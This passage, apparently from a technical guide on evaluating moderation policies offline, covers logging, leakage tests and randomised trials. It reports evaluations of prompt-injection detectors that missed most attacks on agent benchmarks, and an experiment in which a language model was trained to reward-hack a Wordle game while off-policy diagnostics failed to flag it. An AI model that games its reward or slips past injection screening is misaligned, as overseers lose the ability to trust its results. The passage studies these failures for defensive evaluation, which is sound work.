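Narrower windows bring the state closer to the moment of decision. With two-minute windows, an insult three minutes before a warning always falls in an earlier window than the warning. It may fall two windows earlier, so the state has to include more than the most recent window.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) points out that shorter windows would be better with unlimited data, partly because the state would reflect more of what influenced each treatment. With limited data, the extra decisions from shorter windows can make the learned policy unstable. They also make evaluation harder, because importance weights multiply over more steps. A two-hour thread has 12 steps with ten-minute windows and 60 with two-minute windows.

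Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same group of sepsis patients. They also tested policies on data with a different window length to make the comparison fairer, for instance by repeating a four-hour decision over four one-hour steps. The results varied with the training method, but policies with one-hour and two-hour windows had the best and most stable estimates overall when training used a fixed model of the doctors' decisions. These results give reason to question the four-hour convention, but they don't establish which window would be best for patients, because the scores are off-policy estimates from binned records.

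### What a summary has to keep

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out when a summarised log is enough to evaluate a candidate policy. They assume that the full history contains every confounder and that the evaluator knows both the logging policy and the candidate. The summary allows an exact estimate of the candidate's value, whatever the outcomes turn out to be, if and only if all histories with the same summary have the same importance weight for each action. Otherwise the summary merges histories that the estimate must weight differently, and collecting more summarised data won't separate them.

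Suppose a candidate policy warns a thread that has received three reports in the past ten minutes, but the log stores only the number of reports in each five-minute block. For a decision at 12:13, the evaluator needs the reports since 12:03. The block from 12:00 to 12:05 may include reports made before 12:03, and the block from 12:10 to 12:15 may include reports made after the decision.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar rule on data from HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts that encourage people to walk. The rule depends on whether a person took fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. They grouped the minute-by-minute step counts into wider blocks and counted how many times, out of 6,590 moments, they could no longer tell whether the person had taken fewer than 150 steps. Their counts are medians over different starting points for the blocks.

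| Width of the blocks | Moments without a clear answer |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.6% |
| 10 minutes | 13.4% |
| 15 minutes | 19.8% |
| 30 minutes | 48.9% |

Restoring the 40-minute total that the study had recorded before each decision resolved every case. A forum could likewise store the exact inputs its software used at each decision. Those records would be enough to evaluate policies based on the same inputs, but evaluating a later policy that counts reports over twenty minutes would require the original events.

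### Working with the original times

With an unbinned log, the state for the warning at 12:15 is everything up to that moment, which includes the insult but not the apology. The reward covers what happens between this decision and the next, however long that takes.

The *semi-Markov decision process* extends the standard model to such gaps. If the gap after a decision lasts Δt, then in the target for fitted Q-evaluation, r becomes the discounted sum of the rewards during the gap and γ becomes γ^Δt. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the value of the next state is discounted to 98% after a two-minute gap and 55% after an hour. A model that treated each gap as one step would apply the same discount to both. Frost and colleagues used this framework for their best-performing policies, and *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* presents a way to add it to nearly any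 offline method that learns values.

This framework can evaluate what a policy does each time somebody consults it. A moderation policy may also have to choose when to act, and warning two minutes after an insult could work better than warning after twenty. In *Time After Time*, Wald, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of actions as part of the policy. For each point in a logged history, their method samples when the candidate policy would next act and finds the first moment when its decisions differ from the logged ones. For example, the log may show that a moderator issued a warning at 12:15. If the candidate would have warned at 12:13, the method uses its current estimate of how the thread would continue after a warning at that time. If the candidate would still have been waiting at 12:15, the method estimates how the thread would continue without the moderator's warning.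 The method's steps through time are therefore shorter when more is happening.

In simulations of tumour growth and time to failure, this approach did better than methods that divide time into steps. It still needs a log without hidden confounders, and it can't show how people react to an instant automated warning if no moderator ever warned anyone within ten seconds.

Outcomes can also influence when decisions happen. On many forums, moderators open a thread because users have reported it, so the log has more decisions about threads that are going badly. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Irregularly-Spaced, Outcome-Dependent Observation Times* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) models the process that produces the decision times together with the states and actions. The insulin trial doesn't have this problem because its decision times were random.

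All of these methods depend on accurate timestamps. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) notes that hospital staff may chart a treatment late or record it wrongly, so the action in the data may not be the one the patient received. A forum's software can usually record the time of a warning to the second, but moderators may log other interventions by hand, such as a private message or a spoken warning in a voice channel. If a moderator sends a private warning at 12:15 and logs it at 12:20, the apology at 12:18 again appears to come before the warning, even without binning.

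## Offline tests that expose a policy built on artifacts

Accurate timestamps remove some artifacts from a log, but developers also need ways to find artifacts they haven't thought of. They can run the following tests before a policy acts on any live thread. The fastest test takes minutes of computing, and the slowest can take weeks.

### Trivial policies

The first test compares the candidate with trivial policies nobody would want: never intervening, always intervening, intervening at random as often as the moderators did, and repeating the last decision. Evaluators score these policies with the same metric and off-policy estimator they plan to use for the candidate. If a trivial policy comes close to the candidate's score, that score is poor evidence that the candidate moderates well.

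F1 is easy to inflate this way when interventions are common. If a share p of the cases are positive, always intervening has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

2p / (1 + p).

Flagging everything would earn an F1 score of only 18% in the imaginary forum, where moderators warned 10% of threads. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested their company's attack detector on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks, where flagging everything would score 84.4%. The F1 formula implies that about 73% of the prompts were attacks. In the facilitation study by Tsirmpas and colleagues, OLMo 7B intervened almost every time and scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on three collections of spoken discussions. The trained classifier scored about 0.50 on each, so choosing by F1 alone would have selected OLMo over the classifier.

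Some published detectors are themselves close to the trivial policy of flagging everything. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested the prompt-injection detector JasperLS on 7,504 harmless excerpts from emails, web pages and software documentation, and the detector flagged 99.9% of them.

Trivial policies also expose bad value estimates, as when an estimate ranked never treating sepsis patients above the doctors' decisions. But a policy built on an artifact will pass this comparison if the artifact predicts the label well. In the imaginary forum, the locked-flag rule agrees with the moderators on 98.6% of threads, compared with 90% for never warning, 82% for warning on a random 10% of threads, and 10% for always warning.

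### A model that never reads the posts

The next test, described earlier, is to train a model on every field except the posts. In the imaginary forum, this model would use the locked flag and score 98.6%. A high score doesn't prove that the candidate uses the same fields.

The model can't find traces inside the text, such as a standard notice that moderators paste into threads they warn. Text length is easy to check, though. Goehausen and Sousa calculate the correlation between a prompt's length and the detector's score, and treat anything above 0.3 or below -0.3 as a warning sign. They also calculate it for each benchmark separately, because opposite biases in two benchmarks can cancel out.

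They also train a classifier to distinguish training examples from test examples, which should be impossible if the split is fair. A forum would learn more by training one to distinguish logged threads from live threads recorded at the moment of decision. The locked flag appears on 1,040 of the 10,000 logged threads and on no live ones, so a classifier using only that flag would have an AUC of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even a small departure from 0.5 therefore deserves an explanation.

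Another of their checks compares the detector's existing predictions with randomly shuffled labels. This check can't reveal an artifact, because any fixed set of predictions matches shuffled labels only by chance, whatever the detector has learned.

### Removing a suspected trace

Developers can test a suspect field by deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the scores. Without the locked flag, a model with no other informative fields would drop to 90%. A large drop shows that the score depended on the field, but a small drop is ambiguous because other fields may carry the same information.

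Fomin offers a way to find suspects that nobody has named. The classifiers in that study gave a weight to each of many features of a language model's internal activity. For feature j, the *retention* is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, so each lost at least half its weight, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was left out. Six of those 14 were much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones and would have looked like good evidence in a simple count. The cut-off of 0.5 is a judgment call, and moving it between 0.3 and 0.7 changes the share of suspects from 14% to 56%. A forum could calculate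 the same quantity by leaving out one community at a time.

Finding suspect features is easier than fixing the model. As described earlier, disabling those 14 features hardly changed the score. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified a prompt's source. Overall accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. The information that identified the source apparently overlapped with information about attacks.

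### Holding out periods, communities, moderators and sources

A random split can't catch a shortcut that works throughout the log, so evaluators can instead keep an entire group out of training and test on it. The choice of group depends on the suspected shortcut:

- Holding out the months after the election campaign would expose the rule based on the word "ballot".
- Holding out a community tests whether the model has only memorised each community's usual removal rate.
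- Holding out a moderator tests whether it recognises that person's habits or favourite phrases.
- Holding out a data source tests whether it recognises where a post came from.

Near-duplicates also need to stay on the same side of the train/test split. Goehausen and Sousa group prompts that share about 80% of their short character sequences, so a reworded copy of a training prompt can't end up in the test set.

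Fomin provides the clearest recent measurement of how much this matters for safety classifiers. The study trained on all but one of its prompt datasets, tested on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. The results below come from classifiers that use the internal activity of four language models:

| Language model | AUC, random splits | AUC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
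| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of malicious–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. This increase doesn't appear on the datasets' official test sets, where the AUC is 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Part of the increase may come from the calculation, which pools scores from separately trained classifiers that may not share a scale. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell when training excluded other prompts from the same dataset, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one and from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

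An average can hide how unpredictable the results are. The classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in the held-out InjecAgent dataset, while the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Liu tested fifteen released detectors on the tool outputs they would screen inside an AI agent. Liu collected harmless outputs by replaying the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu then inserted malicious text into the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every changed output an attack. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs.

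The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in an older benchmark, BIPIA, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so a team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have unknowingly tested it on inputs from its training data. At its normal threshold, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a confirmation that a password had been updated, and would have interrupted about 60% of the tasks.

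Having seen an attack in training did not by itself explain where PIGuard worked. It had seen 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. When Liu placed the 62 attacks inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had seen and 55.8% of the others. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had trained on text laid out like an agent's input and shared no data with any of the benchmarks in Liu's search. It caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks on those two benchmarks, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. For a forum, this suggests holding out formats as well as sources, because a model trained on single posts may fail on the same insults inside a long thread.

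Research on hate speech shows the same problem. In *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), Portuguese models trained on general social media missed nearly all hate speech aimed at minorities, and a model trained on hate speech aimed at minorities did badly on general social media. *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes it as a common failure for models to do well on one dataset but transfer poorly to others.

A drop in score doesn't always mean the model used a shortcut. In *PersonaHate*, one model's F1 was 89.8% on one test set and 70.9% on another, but the datasets define hate differently. The held-out group may also be harder to classify. Evaluators can check this by training another model with part of that group included. If that model also scores low on the rest of the group, the difficulty probably lies in the posts or their labels.

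Holding out groups also misses any artifact that all the groups share. If moderators lock threads at similar rates in every community, the locked-flag rule will score about 98.6% on each held-out community and each later month.

### Paired edits

The tests so far compare scores over many posts. A paired edit changes one post, as in the earlier swap of "ignore" for "dismiss". The policy's decision should change if and only if the post's meaning does.

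*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is an early test suite of this kind for hate speech detectors. It has 3,728 short posts in 29 groups, and each group tests one ability. Eleven groups contain harmless posts that closely resemble hateful ones, the way "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". The researchers chose the abilities after reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Five annotators checked every post, and the researchers dropped those whose label was in doubt.

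They tested two classifiers based on the language model BERT and two commercial products. The table gives the share of posts that each classified correctly:

| Detector | Explicit hatred | Negated hatred, such as "no [group] deserves to die" | Quoting hatred to condemn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first training set | 88.6% | 12.8% | 26.6% |
| BERT, second training set | 90.7% | 12.0% | 32.9% |
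| Perspective | 98.6% | 3.8% | 15.6% |
| SiftNinja | 7.9% | 96.2% | 79.8% |

The first three models relied heavily on hostile phrases and were mostly insensitive to the words that reversed their meaning. SiftNinja scores best on the harmless posts only because it flagged few posts of any kind. Evaluators should therefore count a pair of posts as correct only when the model classifies both correctly.

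Changing only the name of the targeted group in a post tests whether a model relies on surface wording. One BERT classifier was right on 34.9% of posts when they named women and on 69% to 74% when the same sentences named any of six other groups. That model is years out of date, but the test works on any model that accepts text.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. Their test posts are short and have no surrounding conversation, so they can't test whether a model understands a thread. A published suite may also end up in training data. *HateBench* (2025) reports that a commercial moderation model scored 0.999 on HateCheck and suggests that the model may have been trained on the test posts.

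A forum can test a policy by editing a thread's fields as well as its words. Adding only the locked flag to a thread reverses the locked-flag rule's decision every time. This test is conclusive, but someone has to think of trying it.

### Outcomes that the policy cannot affect

While the tests above examine the model, another test checks the estimate of the model's value by applying the same estimator to an outcome that no warning could change. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. Since the true effect is zero, an estimate that differs from zero by more than sampling error indicates bias.

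In the imaginary forum, suppose 500 of the 1,000 warned threads and 450 of the other 9,000 include someone moderators had suspended the month before. That makes 950 threads, or 9.5% of the total. A warning today can't change last month's suspensions. But if all threads look alike in the data the estimator uses, it predicts that never warning would cut the share from 9.5% to 5%. An evaluator who saw this would know not to trust the same estimator's forecast of fewer breakdowns.

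The test can also help distinguish the two forums with identical logs, but only because the suspension records add information that those logs lacked. On the forum whose moderators picked threads for no particular reason, past suspensions would be about equally common among warned and unwarned threads.

The control outcome must share causes with the real outcome, and it must not be an input to the estimator, because the estimator would then adjust for it automatically. If the test fails, developers can add past suspensions to the recorded state and look for another control. Even if it passes, other confounders may remain, such as a private message about a quarrel between two people who have never been suspended.

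It also detects leakage poorly. If past suspensions are equally common with and without the locked flag among warned threads, and likewise among unwarned threads, then including the flag in the recorded state gives an estimated share of 9.7% under the locked-flag rule. This is close to the true 9.5% because the rule and the moderators make nearly the same decisions.

### Reading the disagreements

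Experts who read individual threads can often spot problems in a few minutes that a summary statistic hides. The locked-flag rule disagrees with the moderators on just 140 of the 10,000 threads. In 90 of these, it would warn people in threads that moderators had locked for unrelated reasons, perhaps because an event had ended. Someone who read these threads would soon notice that the rule would warn people who are politely saying goodbye.

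The readers shouldn't know which decision came from the policy, and they should write down their reasons. Tsirmpas and colleagues made reasons optional in their survey, received few, and concluded that they should have asked for them. They could only guess why language models had recommended intervening in calm discussions. They didn't ask the models to explain, because earlier research had found such explanations misleading. Readers also need some cases where the policy and the moderators agree, since both may be wrong in the same way.

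*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst et al., 2020) developed a more systematic version for decisions made in sequence. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician, the sepsis system discussed earlier, from 20,090 intensive-care admissions. Training the system produces a model of how patients change after each treatment, and they used that model to simulate what would happen under the learned policy. The warning signs they looked for were treatment far more aggressive than doctors usually gave and predicted outcomes far better than the real ones. They then compared the simulations with the patients' medical notes.

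One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors treating patients in the same recorded state most often gave 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which could have overloaded the patient with fluid. The training data contained only six examples of that treatment in that state, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. Even if the aggressive treatment were no better than the usual one, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time (0.92⁶).

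The other patient, who had advanced lung cancer, died of respiratory failure. All five simulations predicted survival, although the policy controlled only fluids and vasopressors, which don't treat cancer.

Ji and colleagues went back to the full data because two patients chosen for being extreme can't show how common a fault is. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% were still receiving vasopressors in their last four-hour step, compared with 4.9% in the training data. Doctors normally withdraw these drugs and watch the patient before discharge. The researchers suggest the four-hour windows contributed, because a patient who received a drug briefly at the start of the last window appears to leave while still on it.

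The simulated stays also ended too early. The original data preparation cut every record off after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual survival or death there, as if the stay had ended. The model doesn't account for the step number, so it spread these artificial endings over earlier steps. Komorowski and colleagues had checked their model against the average length of stay, which can match even when the distribution of lengths is wrong.

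This kind of inspection finds errors no one thought to test for, but it depends on the readers' knowledge and can't measure a policy's value. It also needs a model that can simulate what happens next. A forum without such a model can still have moderators read the threads where a policy's recommendation is rarest or its predicted benefit is largest.

### Planting an artifact in a simulator

None of these tests measures how often the whole evaluation procedure would miss a bad policy. Researchers can measure this with a simulated forum, where they decide how warnings affect threads and so know which policies are good. They generate a log from the forum and plant an artifact in it, such as a flag that appears after 95% of warnings. They train a policy on the log and evaluate it as they would a real one. Then they run it in the simulator, where the flag is absent when the policy decides whether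 to warn. If the policy never warns anyone but the evaluation approved it, the evaluation can't detect that artifact. Repeating the exercise without the flag shows how often the evaluation rejects a good policy. Researchers did something similar in the insulin trial, training policies on four-hour windows and then running them on virtual patients.

Medicine now has simulators that could serve this purpose. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used clinical records to model individual patients with sepsis or low blood pressure, whose condition changes continuously between treatments. In one experiment, they generated a log with a policy trained directly on each patient's simulator, trained new policies on that log, and ran them all on ten test patients. They scored organ failure after 96 hours, with lower scores being better. The logging policy averaged 5.16, while six policies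 trained offline with two methods averaged between 5.82 and 9.34, so none improved on it. Running the policies in the simulator would therefore have exposed the error in any off-policy estimate that ranked one of those six first.

However, Wang and colleagues learned their simulators from hospital records, so the simulators may have inherited the confounding in those records. This matters less for a test with a planted artifact, because the simulator's own rules determine what is true in the test.

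*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 LessWrong post, planted bad policies instead of a bad log. A small language model played Wordle, a word-guessing game in which a green tile marks a letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The experiment used a reward that overvalued yellow tiles and a separate true score for solving the puzzle quickly. The log contained 2,000 games with exact propensities.

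Seven attempts to produce reward hacking through ordinary training failed, so the experimenter trained the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. The subtlest resulting model solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 58% for the logging policy, but took longer. Its flawed reward rose from 0.396 to 0.527, while its true score fell from 0.256 to 0.207.

Effective sample size reflects how far a policy has moved from the logged decisions, not whether the move was good. In the experiment, it was close to zero for all three reward-hacking policies evaluated from the log. But it was also only 3% of the log for a policy that had really improved, below the experiment's minimum of 5%. A policy that had become worse passed with 12%. When the experimenter compared a reward-hacking policy with a harmless one whose weights varied about as much, none of six diagnostics met the preset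 standard for detecting reward hacking specifically.

An accurate estimate wouldn't have solved the problem either. The estimated reward for the most destructive policy happened to be exactly right, at 0.525, well above the logging policy's, but that policy solved only 12.5% of its games. The reward was a poor measure of success, as it would be for a moderation policy rewarded for matching flawed labels.

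The experiment used one small model, one flawed reward and a single run of each evaluation, so the figures may not carry over to other settings. The experiment also shows that a planted fault needs checking. One policy seemed to lower the true score by 0.051, but two repeats of the same training changed the score by −0.002 and +0.002, and the experimenter withdrew the claim.

A simulator tests the evaluation method, not the real policy. If the method finds a planted flag every time, developers know it can detect that kind of flag at that strength. They still don't know whether the real log contains a different artifact, or whether real people respond to warnings as the simulated ones do.

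### The tests applied to the locked-flag rule

The table assumes that moderators lock threads at similar rates in every community and period, and that no other field reveals a lock.

| Test | Result for the 98.6% rule | Exposes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial policies | Beats never (90%), random (82%) and always (10%) | No |
| Model without the posts | Also scores 98.6% | Yes |
| Remove the flag and retrain | Accuracy falls to 90% | Yes |
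| Hold out a period, community or moderator | Still about 98.6% | No |
| Add or remove the flag, leave the text alone | The decision changes every time | Yes |
| Past suspensions as a control outcome | Estimate of 9.7%, true share 9.5% | Barely |
| Read the 140 disagreements | 90 are threads locked for unrelated reasons | Very likely |
| Plant a similar flag in a simulator | Shows whether the evaluation would detect such a rule | Not directly |

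## Randomising interventions and recording their probabilities

Offline tests can expose a bad policy but can't measure the effect of a warning. In the earlier example of two forums with identical logs, 60% of the warned threads on one forum would have broken down without a warning, compared with 5% on the other. A small experiment would distinguish the forums. Whenever moderators decide to warn a thread, software cancels the warning with 5% probability, which leaves about 50 of the 1,000 threads unwarned. About 30 of those 50 break down on the first forum, compared with two or three on the second.

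The moderators may still pick threads for unrecorded reasons, but chance alone decides which of those threads lose their warning. The unrecorded reasons are therefore about equally common among threads with and without warnings. Suppose that 400 of a forum's borderline threads involve an old feud that the log omits. If software tosses a coin for each thread, it will usually put warnings on 180 to 220 of them. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) gives this balance in unknown factors as the reason scientists randomise.

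Random assignment also makes the propensities exact. In the experiment above, the software assigned warnings with a probability of 95%, so nobody has to infer the propensity from the moderators' behaviour. Both options have a probability above zero, so the log will contain outcomes for both. Randomisation doesn't correct a poorly chosen reward, though. If a forum counts only deleted comments as trouble, a trial will accurately measure the effect on deleted comments but not on other kinds of trouble.

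### Randomising each decision in a thread

A forum could randomise once per thread, switching a new policy on or off at the first comment. That would show whether the policy helps overall, but not which of its warnings help. If the policy warns only in heated threads, comparing the moments when it warned with the moments when it didn't is again confounded by how heated the threads were. Klasnja and colleagues point out that randomising people once, at the start of a trial, doesn't protect such comparisons from confounding.

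The way interventions are randomised limits which policies the data can evaluate. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) describes an advertising system that adjusts its bids as a user tires of seeing adverts. The researchers had randomised the adjustment once per user, so they could only evaluate policies that kept it fixed for each user. They then ran a live test of a policy that changed the adjustment for the same user over time, which the offline estimate did not cover.

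A *micro-randomised trial* instead randomises the intervention at every decision point. Klasnja and colleagues developed the design for phone apps that prompt people at particular moments, and their main example is HeartSteps, the walking study mentioned earlier. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly decided whether to suggest some activity, with a 40% probability of making a suggestion, giving up to 210 random decisions per person. They suggest judging each decision by the number of steps the person takes in the following hour.

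Such a trial needs few people because the analysis can compare each person with themselves at other moments. Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available for only half of the suggestions. The trial eventually included 37 adults, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*.

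The app never sent a suggestion to somebody who was driving, because that would be dangerous, or to somebody who was already walking. The log marks these moments as "unavailable", and the trial gives no estimate for them. A forum could likewise exclude credible threats, which moderators would always handle themselves. If users who dislike the suggestions mute the app during the trial, they also become unavailable, and later estimates describe only the users who remain.

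A forum would have to decide how long after a warning to measure the outcome. It is easy to measure whether the next ten comments contain an attack, and that outcome is closely tied to the warning. But a warning that quiets the next ten comments might also drive away the people who would have kept the discussion civil, so the forum needs to record the outcome of the whole thread as well.

### Reviewing an agent's tool calls at random

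Sawarni and colleagues applied this design to AI agents and measured the final outcome of each task. In τ-bench Retail, the simulated customer-support benchmark, they sent each proposed tool call to the reviewer, the language model GPT-6 Luna, with probability one half. They tested two agents, one built on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times, for a total of 2,280 randomised runs per agent.

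They estimated three effects. The table uses a cancelled order as the example:

| Effect | What it compares | Does it need a model of how review effects vary? |
|---|---|---|
| One review, later reviews random | Reviewing this cancellation or not, with coin tosses afterwards | No |
| One review, no later reviews | Reviewing this cancellation or not, with no reviews afterwards | Yes |
| Policy gain | Reviewing every cancellation in the task or never reviewing anything | Yes |

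All three effects rest on four assumptions. The recorded run must match what would happen under the reviews that took place. Each assignment must be random given the recorded history, which the coin toss guarantees. Every decision the policy being evaluated requires must have a probability above zero. A review in one run must not affect another run, which is easy to believe when the customers are simulated.

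Comparing runs with and without a given review estimates the effect of that review when later reviews are left to chance. The researchers also fitted a model to predict outcomes, but it only reduces noise in the estimate. Because the probabilities of review are known, the estimate stays unbiased even if the model is wrong.

The other two effects are harder because few runs follow any particular policy from start to finish. If a task involves ten calls, a run with random reviews matches a given policy at all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so only about two of the 2,280 runs would match. Sawarni and colleagues therefore modelled how the effect of a review depends on 24 features, such as the proposed tool, earlier errors, and whether the customer had confirmed a change. They then corrected each run's outcome wherever the coin and the policy disagreed:

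V(π) = E[ Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) × b(Hₜ; π) ].

Here Y is the outcome of the run and Hₜ is the recorded history at call t. Aₜ is 1 if the coin flip assigned the call to review, and π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy would have reviewed it. The last term, b, is the estimated effect of a review at call t when the policy makes all the later decisions. For example, suppose a run failed (Y = 0), and the coin flips assigned an address lookup to review but not a cancellation. If the policy reviews only cancellations, and the model estimates the two effects as 0.02 and 0.10, the corrected outcome is 0 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08. The average corrected outcome over all runs estimates the policy's value, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the model of b.

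For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing a single call raised the chance of success, whether the call looked up data or changed it. The intervals excluded zero for cancelling orders and changing items but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, although reviewing lookups of account details helped.

Sawarni and colleagues checked the method by running nine review policies directly with the GPT-5 nano agent, 456 times each. Each policy reviewed one type of call and let the rest through. The direct and randomised runs both gave positive estimated gains for all nine policies, with overlapping 95% intervals. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell inside the interval from the randomised runs.

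This is good evidence for the method, since the direct runs don't depend on the model of review effects. But it can't reveal small errors. If the baseline of never reviewing also had 456 runs and about half the tasks succeeded, each direct estimate has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The outcome also counts only task success, so a positive gain doesn't show that a review was worthwhile overall.

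Evaluating the nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, excluding the baseline. The 2,280 randomised runs can also be used to evaluate a tenth policy proposed later. The saving in runs grows with the number of candidate policies, provided they act on information in the recorded history.

On a second benchmark, ToolSandbox, the agent used a simulated phone. Reviewing the GPT-5 nano agent's calls in the category "time and calculations" raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing calls to a tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The category average alone would not have identified this tool as a promising place to intervene.

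The timestamp result may also be partly luck. The researchers examined 33 tools and 49 groups without correcting for the number of comparisons. If reviews had no effect anywhere, about two or three of the 49 confidence intervals would still exclude zero. The interval for the timestamp tool implies a p-value of roughly 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for 33 tools. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing promising tools in a new trial, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

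They list other limits too. The intervals for policy gains are valid only if the model of review effects has the right form, and the researchers chose its features by hand. The agents were relatively small models, tested on benchmarks that stronger models may find easy. Reviews could occur only at fixed points, such as a tool call, but a useful moment to step in may depend on meaning, such as when an agent contradicts itself. A forum that wants to intervene when a dispute turns personal faces the same difficulty, because it first needs a reliable way to detect that moment.

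### How many threads a trial needs

Suppose 10% of borderline threads break down without a warning, and a forum wants to know whether warnings cut that to 5%. For two equal groups, or *arms*, the usual approximation for the number of threads in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, n is a little over 430, so the forum should plan for about 440 threads per arm.

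Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 threads per arm. Rare outcomes also need large samples, and detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 threads per arm.

A forum can compare two policies using far fewer threads if it randomises only those on which the policies disagree. Suppose a new policy would warn an extra 10% of threads and cut breakdowns among them from 10% to 5%. If the other threads also break down 10% of the time, the rate for the whole forum falls only from 10% to 9.5%. A trial that randomised every thread and compared the overall rates would need about 55,000 threads per arm. If the software first identifies the threads where the policies differ and randomises only those, the trial needs 440 per arm, which the forum would find among about 8,800 threads in total.

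Equal probabilities are usually the most efficient, but a moderate imbalance makes little difference. HeartSteps sent suggestions 40% of the time so as not to annoy people. Warning 40% of threads requires about 4% more threads in total than warning half, whereas warning only 10% requires nearly three times as many.

### What to record at each decision

Randomisation is of little use if the log doesn't preserve it. The software should write the following at the moment of decision, except for the outcomes, which it adds later:

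| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input the policy received, with the time | Later edits, deletions and locks leak into the state |
| The probability of each action, and the policy's version | Evaluators have to guess the propensities |
| Whether the thread was eligible for randomisation | Threads that could never be warned look like unwarned controls |
| The assigned action and the executed action | A warning that failed to send counts as a warning |
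| Later outcomes for every thread, with times | Warned threads may get closer attention than unwarned ones |

The assigned and executed actions can differ because moderators override the software. If moderators cancel warnings in threads that look harmless, the threads that still receive a warning are no longer a random sample. Evaluators should therefore compare threads by assigned action. This measures the effect of assigning a warning, including the effect of overrides.

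Missing probabilities are hard to replace. *Beyond IPS* (2026) had to rely mainly on models of the reward because the advertising system it examines doesn't log probabilities. It recommends trusting offline comparisons only where the log covers enough of what a candidate would do, and testing the other candidates live. Recorded probabilities also let a forum calculate the effective sample size of a planned log. But Li (2026) found in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* that this number is better for comparing ways of collecting data than for ranking candidates within one log.

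The recorded state must also keep the distinctions that a candidate policy's decisions depend on, as the HeartSteps step counts showed. Lee and colleagues worked out how uncertain a policy's value can become when a summary of the state loses those distinctions, and found that the uncertainty can be as large as possible.

Suppose a log labels both angry arguments and friendly banter "fast-moving thread", and contains equal numbers of each. The software warns half of each at random. Half of the warned threads stay civil, and so do half of the others. A candidate policy would warn the arguments and leave the banter alone. If arguments stay civil only when warned, and banter only when left alone, every thread stays civil under the candidate. If the reverse is true, none does. Both possibilities produce the same log, so the share of threads that would stay civil under the candidate could be anything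 from 0 to 1, however many threads are logged.

A log that is too coarse to determine the value of either of two policies may still be enough to compare them. Lee and colleagues show that the difference between the two values can be exact even when both are uncertain, because the decisions the policies share cancel out. Their proof covers a single decision and assumes that the log already holds the actions and outcomes, so it doesn't show what a log of whole threads must contain. Storing the computed inputs is safer than recomputing them later, even from a very detailed log. With minute-by-minute step counts, Lee and colleagues found that applying the 150-step rule at the exact recorded time changed the answer at 1.31% of the decision points.

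### Screening candidates at Adyen

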